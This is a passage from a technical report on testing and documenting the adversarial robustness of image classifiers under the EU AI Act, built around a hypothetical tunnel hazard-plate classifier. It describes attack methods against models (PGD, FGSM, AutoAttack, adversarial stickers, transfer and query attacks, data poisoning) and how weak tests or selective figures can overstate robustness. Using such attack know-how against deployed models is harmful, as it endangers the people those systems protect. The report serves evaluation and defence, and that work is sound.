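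If a provider cannot reasonably use a method, the draft's introduction allows it to apply alternative measures that it can justify in the technical documentation. For example, the tunnel's provider could explain that current tools cannot verify such a large network, and offer attack tests and the attendant's checks instead. This flexibility is sensible because the draft covers many kinds of system, but it could become a loophole if assessors accept "too expensive" as a justification without asking what protection the provider has lost.

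The limited access to such documents is part of a wider dispute. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop harmonised AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters for robustness because outside researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in tests that a defence's designers considered adequate.

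### The international standards on neural networks

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, are also developing a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, ISO/IEC 24029-2, appeared in 2023. According to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, it explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties. One such property is stability, which means that the output stays the same under a specified set of changes. For the tunnel, this could mean that the class never changes when each pixel value moves by at most 8 levels.

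Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks covers statistical methods, which work on larger networks but cannot guarantee robustness. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists Part 3 as a draft in a February 2026 edition. The December 2025 text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), requires organisations to specify their robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project. They must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. If they have no threshold at the start, they must set one during development, using a baseline performance test.

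The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes, which is valuable for the tunnel because a smuggler could attack in fog. If deployment changes the hardware or arithmetic precision, the draft recommends checking that the network still meets its thresholds.

Some of the measurement methods are weaker. One compares performance under normal and difficult conditions:

$$\text{performance drop}=\text{clean accuracy}-\text{robust accuracy}$$

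The draft treats a system as robust if this drop is below the threshold, which can favour a worse model. For example, if the threshold is 30 percentage points, a second tunnel classifier that performs badly even on unaltered plates could count as robust because its performance has less room to fall.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained tunnel classifier | 93% | 49% | 44 points | Fails |
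| Second classifier | 60% | 40% | 20 points | Passes |

The first classifier is more accurate both with and without an attack, yet only the second passes. The draft treats ordinary performance as a separate property, so a careful organisation would set minimum levels for it too. Setting a minimum level for robust accuracy as well would be safer.

Another suggested measure is the entropy of the model's output probabilities:

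$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over several classes and low when it is confident in one. The draft suggests that low entropy across all predictions indicates greater robustness, but this can be misleading because a model can also be confident in wrong answers. In the earlier example of gradient masking, scores of 12, 10 and 4 give an entropy of about 0.53 bits. Multiplying every score by 100 brings the entropy almost to zero but makes the classifier no more robust.

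The last clause covers adversarial robustness in two sentences. It proposes measuring the share of inputs that the model misclassifies when each input can be changed by up to a fixed amount. The methods it names for producing these changes are PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step search that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It does not require or recommend using several attacks, a minimum number of steps or an adaptive attack.

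This undermines the rules about thresholds. If FGSM left the tunnel classifier with 68% robust accuracy, the 25-point drop would meet the 30-point threshold. Under the full suite, the drop is 44 points and the classifier fails. Both tests would use the same images, the same limit and a threshold set in advance. FGSM can serve as a quick check for gradient masking, but it should not be used to decide whether a model passes.

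### Guidance from Spain and the United States

AESIA has also published a cybersecurity guide to Article 15 (AESIA, 2025). Its advice on testing is much better than some of its advice on defences. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

The guide recommends that one team develop the model while a "red team" attacks it with full, partial or no knowledge of how it works. In one example, the red team tests an AI system that helps decide who receives public aid. The red team automates its attacks, repeats them whenever the developers change the model, and adds new ones as researchers discover them. The tunnel's developers could follow the same routine, though they would still need people to design adaptive attacks.

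To resist adversarial examples, however, the guide recommends defensive distillation, randomising the inputs, and a method that limits the model's gradients. Researchers broke defensive distillation in 2016 and a defence based on random resizing in 2018, after finding that the original tests had mishandled the gradients. A provider that relied on these methods could follow official advice and still have a model that is easy to fool. Randomised smoothing differs from these methods because it comes with a guarantee.

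AESIA also recommends adding known adversarial examples to the training set to prevent attackers from making the model give a particular wrong answer. This resembles adversarial training but may not involve generating new attacks at every training step. The guide advises developers to obscure the model too, but this does not make it more robust.

The guide suggests open-source tools for testing, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox. These tools save work, but their settings need checking because ART's version of one attack did far worse than the original code in the comparison by Cinà, Rony and colleagues.

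AESIA's separate robustness guide gives examples of simpler tests. An image classifier that recognises a car should still recognise it when the image is rotated by 5 degrees. A system that detects false reports to the police should give similar answers after random changes to 5% of the words. According to the guide, such a result applies only to the sample tested. Random word changes are also a much weaker test than changes chosen by an attacker.

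The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* defines common terms for attacks and defences, and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It identifies three types of defence that have held up comparatively well against evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It also notes that these defences reduce accuracy and require more computing power. Its assessment agrees much better with the published attack results than AESIA's list does, but the guidance sets no pass mark, and following it creates no legal presumption of conformity in Europe.

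### Are the rules too vague?

Drawing on law and machine learning, Nolte, Rateike and Finck criticise Article 15 of the Act for leaving important terms unclear, including what it means for a system to perform "consistently" (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). They also point out that its requirements apply to whole AI systems, while most robustness research tests individual models. A provider therefore cannot use a model's published robust accuracy as direct evidence of compliance.

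They also find that robustness requirements differ between kinds of AI. High-risk systems must meet requirements for both robustness and cybersecurity, but for general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 expressly requires cybersecurity and not robustness. Its duties to test these models and reduce systemic risks may cover some robustness failures, but would not clearly cover an ordinary error caused by unusual, non-malicious inputs.

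A layered set of standards could make the rules more precise without imposing one test on every system. The first layer, a general standard, would require a threat model, thresholds set in advance and a search for the strongest practical attack. A second layer would specify tests for a type of task, such as image classification, and a third would cover a particular use, such as reading hazard plates. The Luxembourg list already includes a draft on evaluating accuracy in computer vision alongside the general drafts. But each extra layer needs experts and time, and CEN and CENELEC have struggled to finish even the general standards.

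There is a good case for keeping the law itself flexible. If legislators had written a list of approved defences in mid-2016, they might have included defensive distillation, which failed within months. A fixed limit of 8 levels of change per pixel would match the attacks tested in many research papers but wouldn't cover the smuggler's tape. A single minimum for robust accuracy would be too strict for some systems with strong outer safeguards and too lenient for others.

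Those arguments support flexibility about defences and pass marks. They are much weaker support for vague testing rules, because the same model can score 61% or 49% depending on how hard testers search for successful attacks. A standard could require testing with adaptive attacks and a full account of those that succeed, while letting providers choose adversarial training or a better defence.

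## What should a record of residual robustness contain?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their test reports, but lets them decide much of what the reports contain. A good record of residual robustness starts with a claim that further testing could disprove. It then describes the tests, the failures and the gaps in enough detail for someone else to check the claim.

### A claim that testers can disprove

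A developer who says only that the tunnel classifier "is robust" has not made a testable claim, because no particular result would contradict it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as a statement that an identified system will keep behaving acceptably under specified conditions, with stated criteria for acceptable behavior.

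Athalye and colleagues offered a model sentence, in which a defence keeps 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and can change each value by at most 0.031. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is the same limit as the tunnel's 8 levels out of 255. The sentence is easy to test, but it doesn't identify the version of the model or the test images, and it sets no acceptance criterion. The tunnel developers could fill those gaps like this:

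> Version 2.0 of the classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 45% on plate images from this tunnel's camera when an attacker with a full copy of the weights changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels. This criterion requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 45% under the full attack suite.

The classifier's interval of 46–52% meets this criterion. If someone found an attack that fooled the classifier on ten more images, the lower end would fall to 44.9% and the classifier would no longer meet it.

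It helps to write down in advance what would overturn a claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. It asks developers to state which results would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions before testing.

### What should a robustness audit cover?

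Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a robustness test from an audit. A test produces a result such as the 49%, while an audit judges whether the evidence supports the claim. To find out what such an audit should cover, they screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". In response to the practitioners' comments, they added a 44th requirement on outside components, such as another company's model or cloud service.

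Several of the requirements bear directly on a record of residual robustness:

- Auditors should define which parts of the system they cover, which disturbances they test and which conditions they exclude, and justify the exclusions.
- The audit report should identify the evidence, the model, the data and the test conditions, along with unresolved problems.
- Auditors should narrow their conclusion if they could not inspect something, or if they lacked the time or computing power for some tests.
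- Auditors should compare properties such as accuracy, fairness and privacy before and after developers try to make the system more robust.

Practitioners disagreed more about the requirement on training methods that improve robustness, such as adversarial training. It had 73% support, and only the requirement to involve stakeholders according to their exposure to risk had less, at 72%. The survey results describe the training requirement as one to apply such methods, and one practitioner warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final version, auditors assess whether the training worked.

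Practitioners disagreed most openly about standard metrics. Although 83% supported them, 11% were opposed, and several wanted comparable results without requiring every audit to use the same tools. Others questioned whether dashboards should be mandatory, or worried about the burden on low-risk systems. A sensible compromise for the tunnel is to report a common measure, such as robust accuracy at 8 levels, alongside the custom sticker test.

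These ratings are weak evidence that the requirements improve audits. About four-fifths of the respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. People also readily agree that good documentation is desirable. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits or checked whether different auditors using them reach similar conclusions.

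The literature search behind the 44 requirements included only papers with words such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed technical studies of attacks. None of the requirements specifically calls for an adaptive attack. The list is useful for spotting missing topics, but a record needs more detail about the attacks.

### What model cards leave out

The best-known format for documenting a model is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections, including intended use, training data, test results and caveats. It recommended breaking down the results by group and conditions such as lighting, with confidence intervals.

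"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card comparing two versions of a toxic-comment classifier. The first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. Anyone using the classifier would therefore need the results for their own version.

The format has room for the tunnel classifier's results by class and in fog, but none of its nine sections is about attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes a tenth section on security, covering the risk of attack, the results of security tests, and defences, including whether the developers used adversarial training. This would be an improvement, but the proposal doesn't require a threat model or the attack settings, so the tunnel developers could write "adversarial training: yes" and "robust accuracy: 61%" and appear to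 meet its requirements.

Developers often leave even the existing sections incomplete. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually checked 500 cards and found that about 74% gave no information about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of another 100 cards, so the result depends heavily on which cards researchers examine and what they count. However, *AI Transparency Atlas* found that safety-critical information was often missing, and *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that cards rarely describe measures for security or robustness.

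A completed limitations section may not help much either. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in about 89% of the completed limitations sections among the top 100 cards. A tunnel operator would not learn from such a disclaimer that stickers fool the classifier.

### The fields and the errors they prevent

A record of residual robustness can be an attachment to a model card or a separate document. Each field below prevents a particular mistake.

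| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| System and version | Applying the results to a model that nobody tested |
| Claim and acceptance criterion | Choosing the pass mark after seeing the result |
| Training recipe and training attack | Treating a test with the training attack as independent evidence |
| Same model before adversarial training | Crediting the training with robustness the model already had, or missing what the training cost |
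| Threat model | Applying a figure for small pixel changes to stickers |
| Attack code and settings | Mistaking a faulty attack for a robust model |
| Computing time and attempts | Treating a brief search as a thorough one |
| Test data kept apart from training | Reporting the classifier's 74% on training images instead of its 61% on new ones |
| Results by class | Hiding a weak class behind the average |
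| Side effects | Presenting a gain in robustness as if it had cost nothing |
| Attacks that still succeed | Assuming that the remaining failures are rare or harmless |
| Untested conditions | Assuming that testers covered everything not listed as a failure |
| Date and tester | Relying on an outdated result, or mistaking a developer's own test for an outside one |

The version field should identify the exact weights, for example with a checksum. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Outside testers also need the model and its code. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their 2018 study as testing them.

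Test reports often omit settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published test results for AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. More detail does not always help, though. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a short table of varied, carefully adapted attacks rather than a huge table of similar ones. The tunnel's record can summarise the attacks and put the result for each image in an attached file.

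The entry for attacks that still succeed should include the kinds of error they cause as well as the number. In malware detection, for example, defenders may care only about malicious programs that the detector classifies as harmless. At the tunnel, mistaking an explosives plate for one that marks a harmless load could be disastrous, while the opposite mistake might only delay a lorry.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for tracking the causes of AI risks that could help with this field. For each hazard, developers either document evidence that they have reduced its impact to a tolerable level or flag the shortcoming that remains. The tunnel developers would keep listing stickers as a known weakness until a new test showed they had fixed it.

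Appel warns that the people who write the documentation may not have all the security details, which could lead to incomplete or false entries. When a detail is missing, "not known" is a much better entry than a guess.

The tester's identity matters because outside checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also cites research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and models' performance in independent use.

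The record should include the date of the evaluation so that readers can check whether anyone has since found a better attack. If a later attack lowers a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to quote the 80% from then on, because the original figure was wrong.

A language model's record should also specify which safeguards were active during a test, as McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to do. If a model judged the answers, developers should say whether they compared its judgements with those of people or other automated judges. The number of attempts matters more for language models, because the same prompt can get different answers.

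### The completed record for the tunnel classifier

This record uses the results from earlier tests, with a version number, dates, query limit and computing time added for illustration. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Plate classifier 2.0, weights from pass 70, checksum attached. Covers the classifier only, not the attendant or the barrier. |
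| Claim and acceptance criterion | Robust accuracy of at least 45% at 8 levels, using the lower end of the interval under the full suite. Set on 1 September 2026 and met. No criterion set for stickers. |
| Training recipe and training attack | Adversarial training with PGD: limit of 8 levels, 7 steps of 2 levels, random start. Developers chose the weights using 500 validation images. |
| Same model before adversarial training | 97% clean accuracy, 2% under the training attack, 0% under the full suite |
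| Threat model | The attacker wants any wrong class, has the weights and can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. A separate test allows a sticker on up to 5% of the plate. |
| Test data kept apart from training | 1,000 labelled images, not used for training or for choosing the weights |
| Main results | Clean accuracy: 93% (91–95%). Robust accuracy: 61% under the training attack (58–64%), 49% under the full suite (46–52%), 14% with simulated stickers (12–16%). |
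| Other conditions | 33% at 12 levels and 0% at 20; 37% under small rotations and shifts; 88% in light fog and 61% in thick fog, both without an attacker |
| Attack code and settings | Longer PGD (200 steps, 10 starts), AutoAttack, query-only and transfer attacks, and an adaptive attack aimed at all 12 wrong classes. Software versions, full settings and results for each image attached. |
| Computing time and attempts | About 40 hours on one graphics processor; up to 100,000 queries per image in the longer query-only attack |
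| Results by class | Worst class: organic peroxides, 27% under the full suite (15–38%), from only 60 images. Results for all 13 classes attached. |
| Side effects | Clean accuracy for organic peroxides fell from 93% to 78%. Correct guesses about whether an image was in the training data rose from 51% to 56.5%. |
| Attacks that still succeed | Of the 930 images that the classifier reads correctly without an attack, the full suite broke 440 and simulated stickers broke 790. Testers have not yet counted how many dangerous loads the classifier took for harmless ones. |
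| Untested conditions | Printed stickers, dirt, attacks in fog or at night, poisoned training data, and new attackers |
| Date and tester | 5–16 October 2026, by the provider's own test team. No outside test. |

The classifier meets its acceptance criterion even though stickers reduce its accuracy to 14%. The criterion covers only small pixel changes, while a smuggler is more likely to use a sticker. A claim can therefore be precise, testable and supported by the evidence without covering the most likely attack. Including both the sticker result and the lack of a criterion for stickers in the same record makes this gap much harder to overlook.

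### How a summary quoting only 61% would mislead

Suppose the provider's brochure says that adversarial training raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 2% to 61%. Both figures are correct and come from the same attack on the same images. But the tunnel operator would probably take the 61% as a guide to how the classifier handles tampered plates.

On that basis, the operator would expect the classifier to misread 39 out of 100 attacked plates. The full suite makes it misread 51, and simulated stickers make it misread 86. For organic peroxides, the full suite makes it misread 73. The brochure also leaves out the four-point loss in clean accuracy, which affects honest drivers every day.

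Replacing the 61% with 49% would correct only part of this, because that figure also leaves out stickers. Quoting only the 14% would mislead in the other direction, since simulated stickers may work better than printed ones. A fair summary needs several figures:

> The classifier reads 93% of unaltered plates correctly, down from 97% before adversarial training. It reads 49% correctly under the strongest small pixel changes our testers found, and 27% in its worst class. It reads 14% correctly with simulated stickers. We have not tested printed stickers, and nobody outside the company has checked these results.

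This takes three sentences, so a lack of space is a poor reason to quote only the 61%.

### Who should see which fields?

The complete record would also be useful to a smuggler. Appel warns that publishing security details could help attackers create adversarial examples. But if the provider kept everything secret, the tunnel operator could not prepare for the classifier's weaknesses, and the public would have to take the provider's word.

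The provider can instead keep one full record and show different parts of it to different readers. Reuel and colleagues use a similar approach in Evaluation Cards, which present the same underlying data in one view for researchers and another for policy readers. For the tunnel, the division could look like this:

| Information | Public | Deployer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, threat model, main results, side effects, date and tester | Yes | Yes | Yes |
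| Worst class | Figure only | Name and figure | Results for every class and image |
| Stickers that work | Robust accuracy only | Robust accuracy and what staff should look for | Working designs |
| Untested conditions | Summary | Full list | Full list |
| Training recipe and attack settings | Summary | Summary | Full details and code |
| Weights and test images | No | Only what the system needs to run | Yes, under secure access |

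These versions should differ, for example, in whether they name the worst class. The public should know that the classifier is much weaker on one kind of plate, but naming organic peroxides would help a smuggler choose which plate to alter. The tunnel operator needs the name so that the attendant can check the papers of every lorry with that plate. The provider could include the name in the instructions for use that the Act requires.

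Secrecy offers only limited protection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing security rule that a defence should work even if the attacker knows how it operates. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

The tunnel's sticker designs don't meet these conditions. Anyone with a copy of the classifier could search for similar designs, and the provider would probably have to retrain the classifier to stop the designs from working. Withholding the designs may delay an attack, but the provider can't rely on it to prevent one.

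Readers also need a way to check a summary that leaves out sensitive details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to publish summaries of its safety reports without those details. It scores the company 90% for sharing results but 50% for having third parties replicate them, because the company's framework doesn't require replication.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the withheld details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement in their report. At the tunnel, an outside auditor could rerun the sticker test and confirm the 14% figure without revealing any designs. The auditor should also disclose who paid for the audit and what the provider did not let them inspect, as Owotogbe and colleagues require.

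## How does the record support approval, and when must the tests be repeated?

The tunnel classifier's record contains test results, but someone still has to use them to justify a decision about opening the barrier. They have to address the finding that simulated stickers reduce accuracy to 14%. Their justification will also hold only for a limited time, because the classifier, the camera and the known attacks will all change after approval.

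### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the question is safety. Many standards and regulations already require one in industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

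The case starts with a claim, for example that a smuggler cannot get explosives into the tunnel by altering a plate. The evidence might be test results, design documents or records from use, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also shows the assumptions and the setting in which the claim should hold.

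A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which safety engineers often call defeaters. An argument can fail even when all its evidence is correct. For example, the tunnel's 49% robust accuracy is correct, but it doesn't support a claim about smugglers if smugglers use tape. The developers can answer a doubt with more evidence or narrow the claim. If they can do neither, they should leave the doubt in the case for the person who makes the decision.

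### The AMLAS method

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. It has six stages:

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and work out which safety requirements apply to the component.
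2. Translate those into measurable requirements for the model, covering at least its performance and its robustness.
3. Show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Test the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is installed.

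Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They suggest starting from the number of signs a careful human driver would miss. They use that number and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. They turn this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection. The model must reach that score in rain, fog and glare, and when the sign is damaged or half hidden.

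Everything on that list happens by accident. A classifier could correctly read a plate with random mud over 10% of it and still misread one with a sticker over 5% of it, if an attacker has chosen the sticker's colours. AMLAS allows a requirement about attackers, but its users have to add it at stage 2. AMLAS is also mainly for conventional networks such as image classifiers, not for large language models.

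The car's detector sees each sign in many frames, so it can miss the sign in a few of them and still detect it. A tunnel camera could likewise take 11 pictures of each lorry and accept a class that the classifier gives for at least six of them. In thick fog, where the classifier reads 61% of plates correctly, this would raise the figure to at least 78% if the errors were independent. It would help much less against a sticker, because the sticker appears in all 11 pictures and the testers designed their stickers to work from several angles.

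### The argument for the tunnel classifier

Following AMLAS, the tunnel team starts with a requirement for the whole system. Suppose the operator decides that at most 1% of lorries with a deliberately altered plate may enter under the wrong class. The limit is a percentage of those lorries, not of all traffic, because nobody knows how often smugglers will alter their plates. If the barrier opens on the classifier's output alone, the classifier has to meet the 1% limit by itself.

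| Claim about the classifier | Evidence | Main doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads unaltered plates well | 93% correct | 61% in thick fog, 78% for organic peroxides | Holds on average in clear conditions |
| It resists small pixel changes | 49% correct, which meets the 45% criterion | A better attack may exist | Meets the criterion, but misreads 51% |
| It resists stickers | 14% correct | Printed stickers may work less well | Fails |
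| At most 1% of altered plates get a lorry in under the wrong class | All of the above | Some misreadings only delay a lorry | Fails |

With 14% accuracy against simulated stickers, the model alone does not meet the safety claim. Printed stickers may be less effective than simulated ones, but they would have to fail about 99 times in 100 for the model to meet it. Some misreadings would not endanger the tunnel, such as one that sends a safe load to the attendant. But even if only one misreading in ten disguised a dangerous load, 8.6% of the stickers would succeed, and a smuggler would search for those designs.

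A second problem in this case is that the developers never derived their 45% criterion from a safety requirement, though they rightly set it before testing. Meeting the criterion therefore provides almost no evidence that the barrier can safely open on the classifier's output.

### Can the rest of the system restore the claim?

A system with further checks can tolerate a weak classifier. The chance that a lorry with an altered plate gets in is then

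$$P(\text{admitted})=P(C)\times P(S\mid C)\times P(H\mid C,S)$$

Here *C* means that the classifier misreads the plate, *S* that a second automatic check also misses the problem, and *H* that a human attendant misses it too. Since *P*(*C*) is 86% for stickers, the other two checks must together miss no more than about 1.2% of the cases that reach them.

A second camera with its own classifier is a poor choice for the second check. It sees the same sticker, and adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. Even if the second camera's errors were independent of the first's, both cameras would fail 74% of the time if each had an 86% error rate.

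Electronic cargo papers are a better choice because a sticker doesn't change them. The European Commission's text of Article 15 lists technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness, so a provider has good reason to include such a check. Suppose the papers fail to reveal the problem in 10% of cases and the attendant misses 10% of those. The total is then 0.86%, which is within the limit. But a smuggler who can forge the electronic papers can show the attendant the same forgery. If the attendant therefore misses 60% of the cases that the papers fail to reveal, the total rises to 5.2% and the claim fails. Multiplying error rates that testers measured separately can make a system look much safer than it is.

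The attendant could also look at the plate. The testers kept only stickers that left the plate readable to a person, so an attendant should usually read it correctly. However, someone who sees the classifier's answer first may agree with it, especially if altered plates are very rare. If one in 10,000 lorries has an altered plate, one would arrive about every 20 days at a tunnel used by 500 hazardous-goods lorries a day. The attendant should therefore read the plate before seeing the classifier's answer.

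The operator can test the whole system by sending lorries with altered plates and false papers to the barrier without warning the staff. About 300 attempts with no wrong admissions would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence. With one wrong admission, the test would need about 470 attempts. This test needs no assumption about independence, but it covers only the tricks the testers try.

The third option is to narrow the intended use, which helps if the restriction limits what a misreading can cause. For example, the classifier could be allowed to hold or divert a lorry but never to admit one. The safety claim would then depend on the attendant, and the staged lorries would test that claim. Writing "for unaltered plates only" in the manual would achieve nothing, because smugglers would ignore it. Limiting what the classifier can do is the most convincing option, though it saves the operator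 less work.

A restriction like this might take the classifier out of the high-risk category. Under the Digital Omnibus text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a system used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The tunnel's provider would have to show that a misreading endangers nobody, which is difficult if the attendant relies on the classifier when the queue is long.

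### Who carries out the conformity assessment?

A conformity assessment shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Some involve a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities designate for this work. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes in the Digital Omnibus.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, provider has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
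| Biometric system, no such standards or specifications, or not fully applied | A notified body |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, including the tunnel classifier | The provider |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law specifies, which may be a notified body |
| System that falls under both annexes | Whoever the product law specifies |

The tunnel's provider therefore assesses its own classifier. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to check its quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verify that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. No outsider has to repeat an attack or ask why the record has no criterion for stickers.

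A company selling face recognition would need to have its system assessed by a notified body if there were still no standard or common specification to follow. The tunnel's provider has no robustness standard to follow either, yet it assesses its own system. The Commission can change this by requiring outside assessment for the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

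Self-assessment doesn't remove the provider's liability. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers who breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus also confirms a second way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions. According to the Omnibus's recitals, this applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. Anyone relying on such a declaration for the tunnel should check that it covers adversarial examples, not just passwords and software updates.

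### What an assessor can verify

An assessor's access determines what they can confirm. Owotogbe and colleagues describe black-box access (queries only), white-box access (the weights as well) and "outside-the-box" access, where auditors see development records such as code, data and internal test results.

| Access | What an assessor could verify at the tunnel | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
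| Queries only | Clean accuracy, results by class, performance in fog, printed stickers, query-only and transfer attacks | Whether an attacker with the weights would do better |
| Weights | The full suite, new adaptive attacks, signs of gradient masking, whether the checksum matches | Whether the test images were in the training data |
| Training records | When the provider set the criterion, how it separated the data, which earlier tests it ran | Whether a better attack exists, unless the assessor also has the weights |

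An assessor with only query access can reproduce the most worrying result by putting a sticker on a plate and holding it in front of the camera. Query access is not enough to reproduce the 49% accuracy measured under the full suite of attacks. The strongest query-only attack in the tunnel's tests left 58.8% of images correctly classified, almost ten points more, so an assessor who relied on it would overestimate the classifier's robustness.

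Training records can reveal problems that no attack would find, such as developers trying six versions of the classifier on the test images and reporting the best one. The canary audit also needs the training data.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant to its task. The body can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and it must run suitable tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after a reasoned request, when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

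That order protects trade secrets, but it works poorly for attack testing because the strongest attacks usually need the weights. If a claim concerns an attacker who has the weights, a notified body could argue that it can never verify the claim through queries. It could also write the attack code and require the provider to run it. This would keep the weights on the provider's computers, but the notified body would need a way to confirm that the provider ran the code on the right model.

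### Should outsiders attack the model themselves?

The best argument for independent attack testing is that outsiders such as Tramèr and colleagues have repeatedly broken defences whose designers had tested them in good faith. A provider also benefits from ending its search for attacks early, since each further successful attack makes approval harder. SecureBio's tests of an OpenAI model show that outsiders can find problems in time for the developer to fix them.

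Independent testing has drawbacks, however. Adaptive attacks require skilled people, and there may not be enough of them to test every high-risk system. A thief could steal any extra copy of the weights or of a working sticker design. A weak outside test could give a fragile model an official-looking pass, and the AttackBench results show how easily a poor choice of software could cause this. A notified body may also feel pressure to be lenient, because under Annex VII the provider chooses which body to apply to.

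These costs are a reason to limit independent testing to systems where a successful attack could seriously hurt people and no reliable check would prevent the harm. The tunnel where the classifier's output opens the barrier clearly qualifies. Where the classifier only sorts lorries into queues, an assessor could instead rerun the provider's saved attacks and examine the staged tests.

For the first tunnel, the provider should give the assessor its attack code so that the assessor doesn't spend weeks rebuilding it. The assessor could reproduce the 49%, then spend a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, looking for a stronger attack. The assessor should also check its tools on the vulnerable classifier from before adversarial training.

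### How fine-tuning can undo adversarial training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for example to train the tunnel classifier on a new type of foreign plate. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss on unaltered images but does nothing to keep the worst-case loss under attack low. It can therefore bring back a fragile feature that helps the model read unaltered plates, even if adversarial training had stopped the model from using it.

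Two experiments described earlier suggest that fine-tuning on clean data could make the tunnel classifier less robust. Tsipras and colleagues got less robust networks when they left half of each training batch unaltered, and the German X-ray network lost most of its robustness when researchers retrained it on poisoned data. Neither group fine-tuned a finished robust model on clean data alone, so the experiments don't show how much robustness the tunnel classifier would lose.

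Developers can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning, which should reduce the loss of robustness. They still need to repeat the test because fine-tuning changes the weights. Even continued adversarial training can lower robustness on unseen images, as it did in the tunnel's training run after pass 70.

### Lower precision and new hardware

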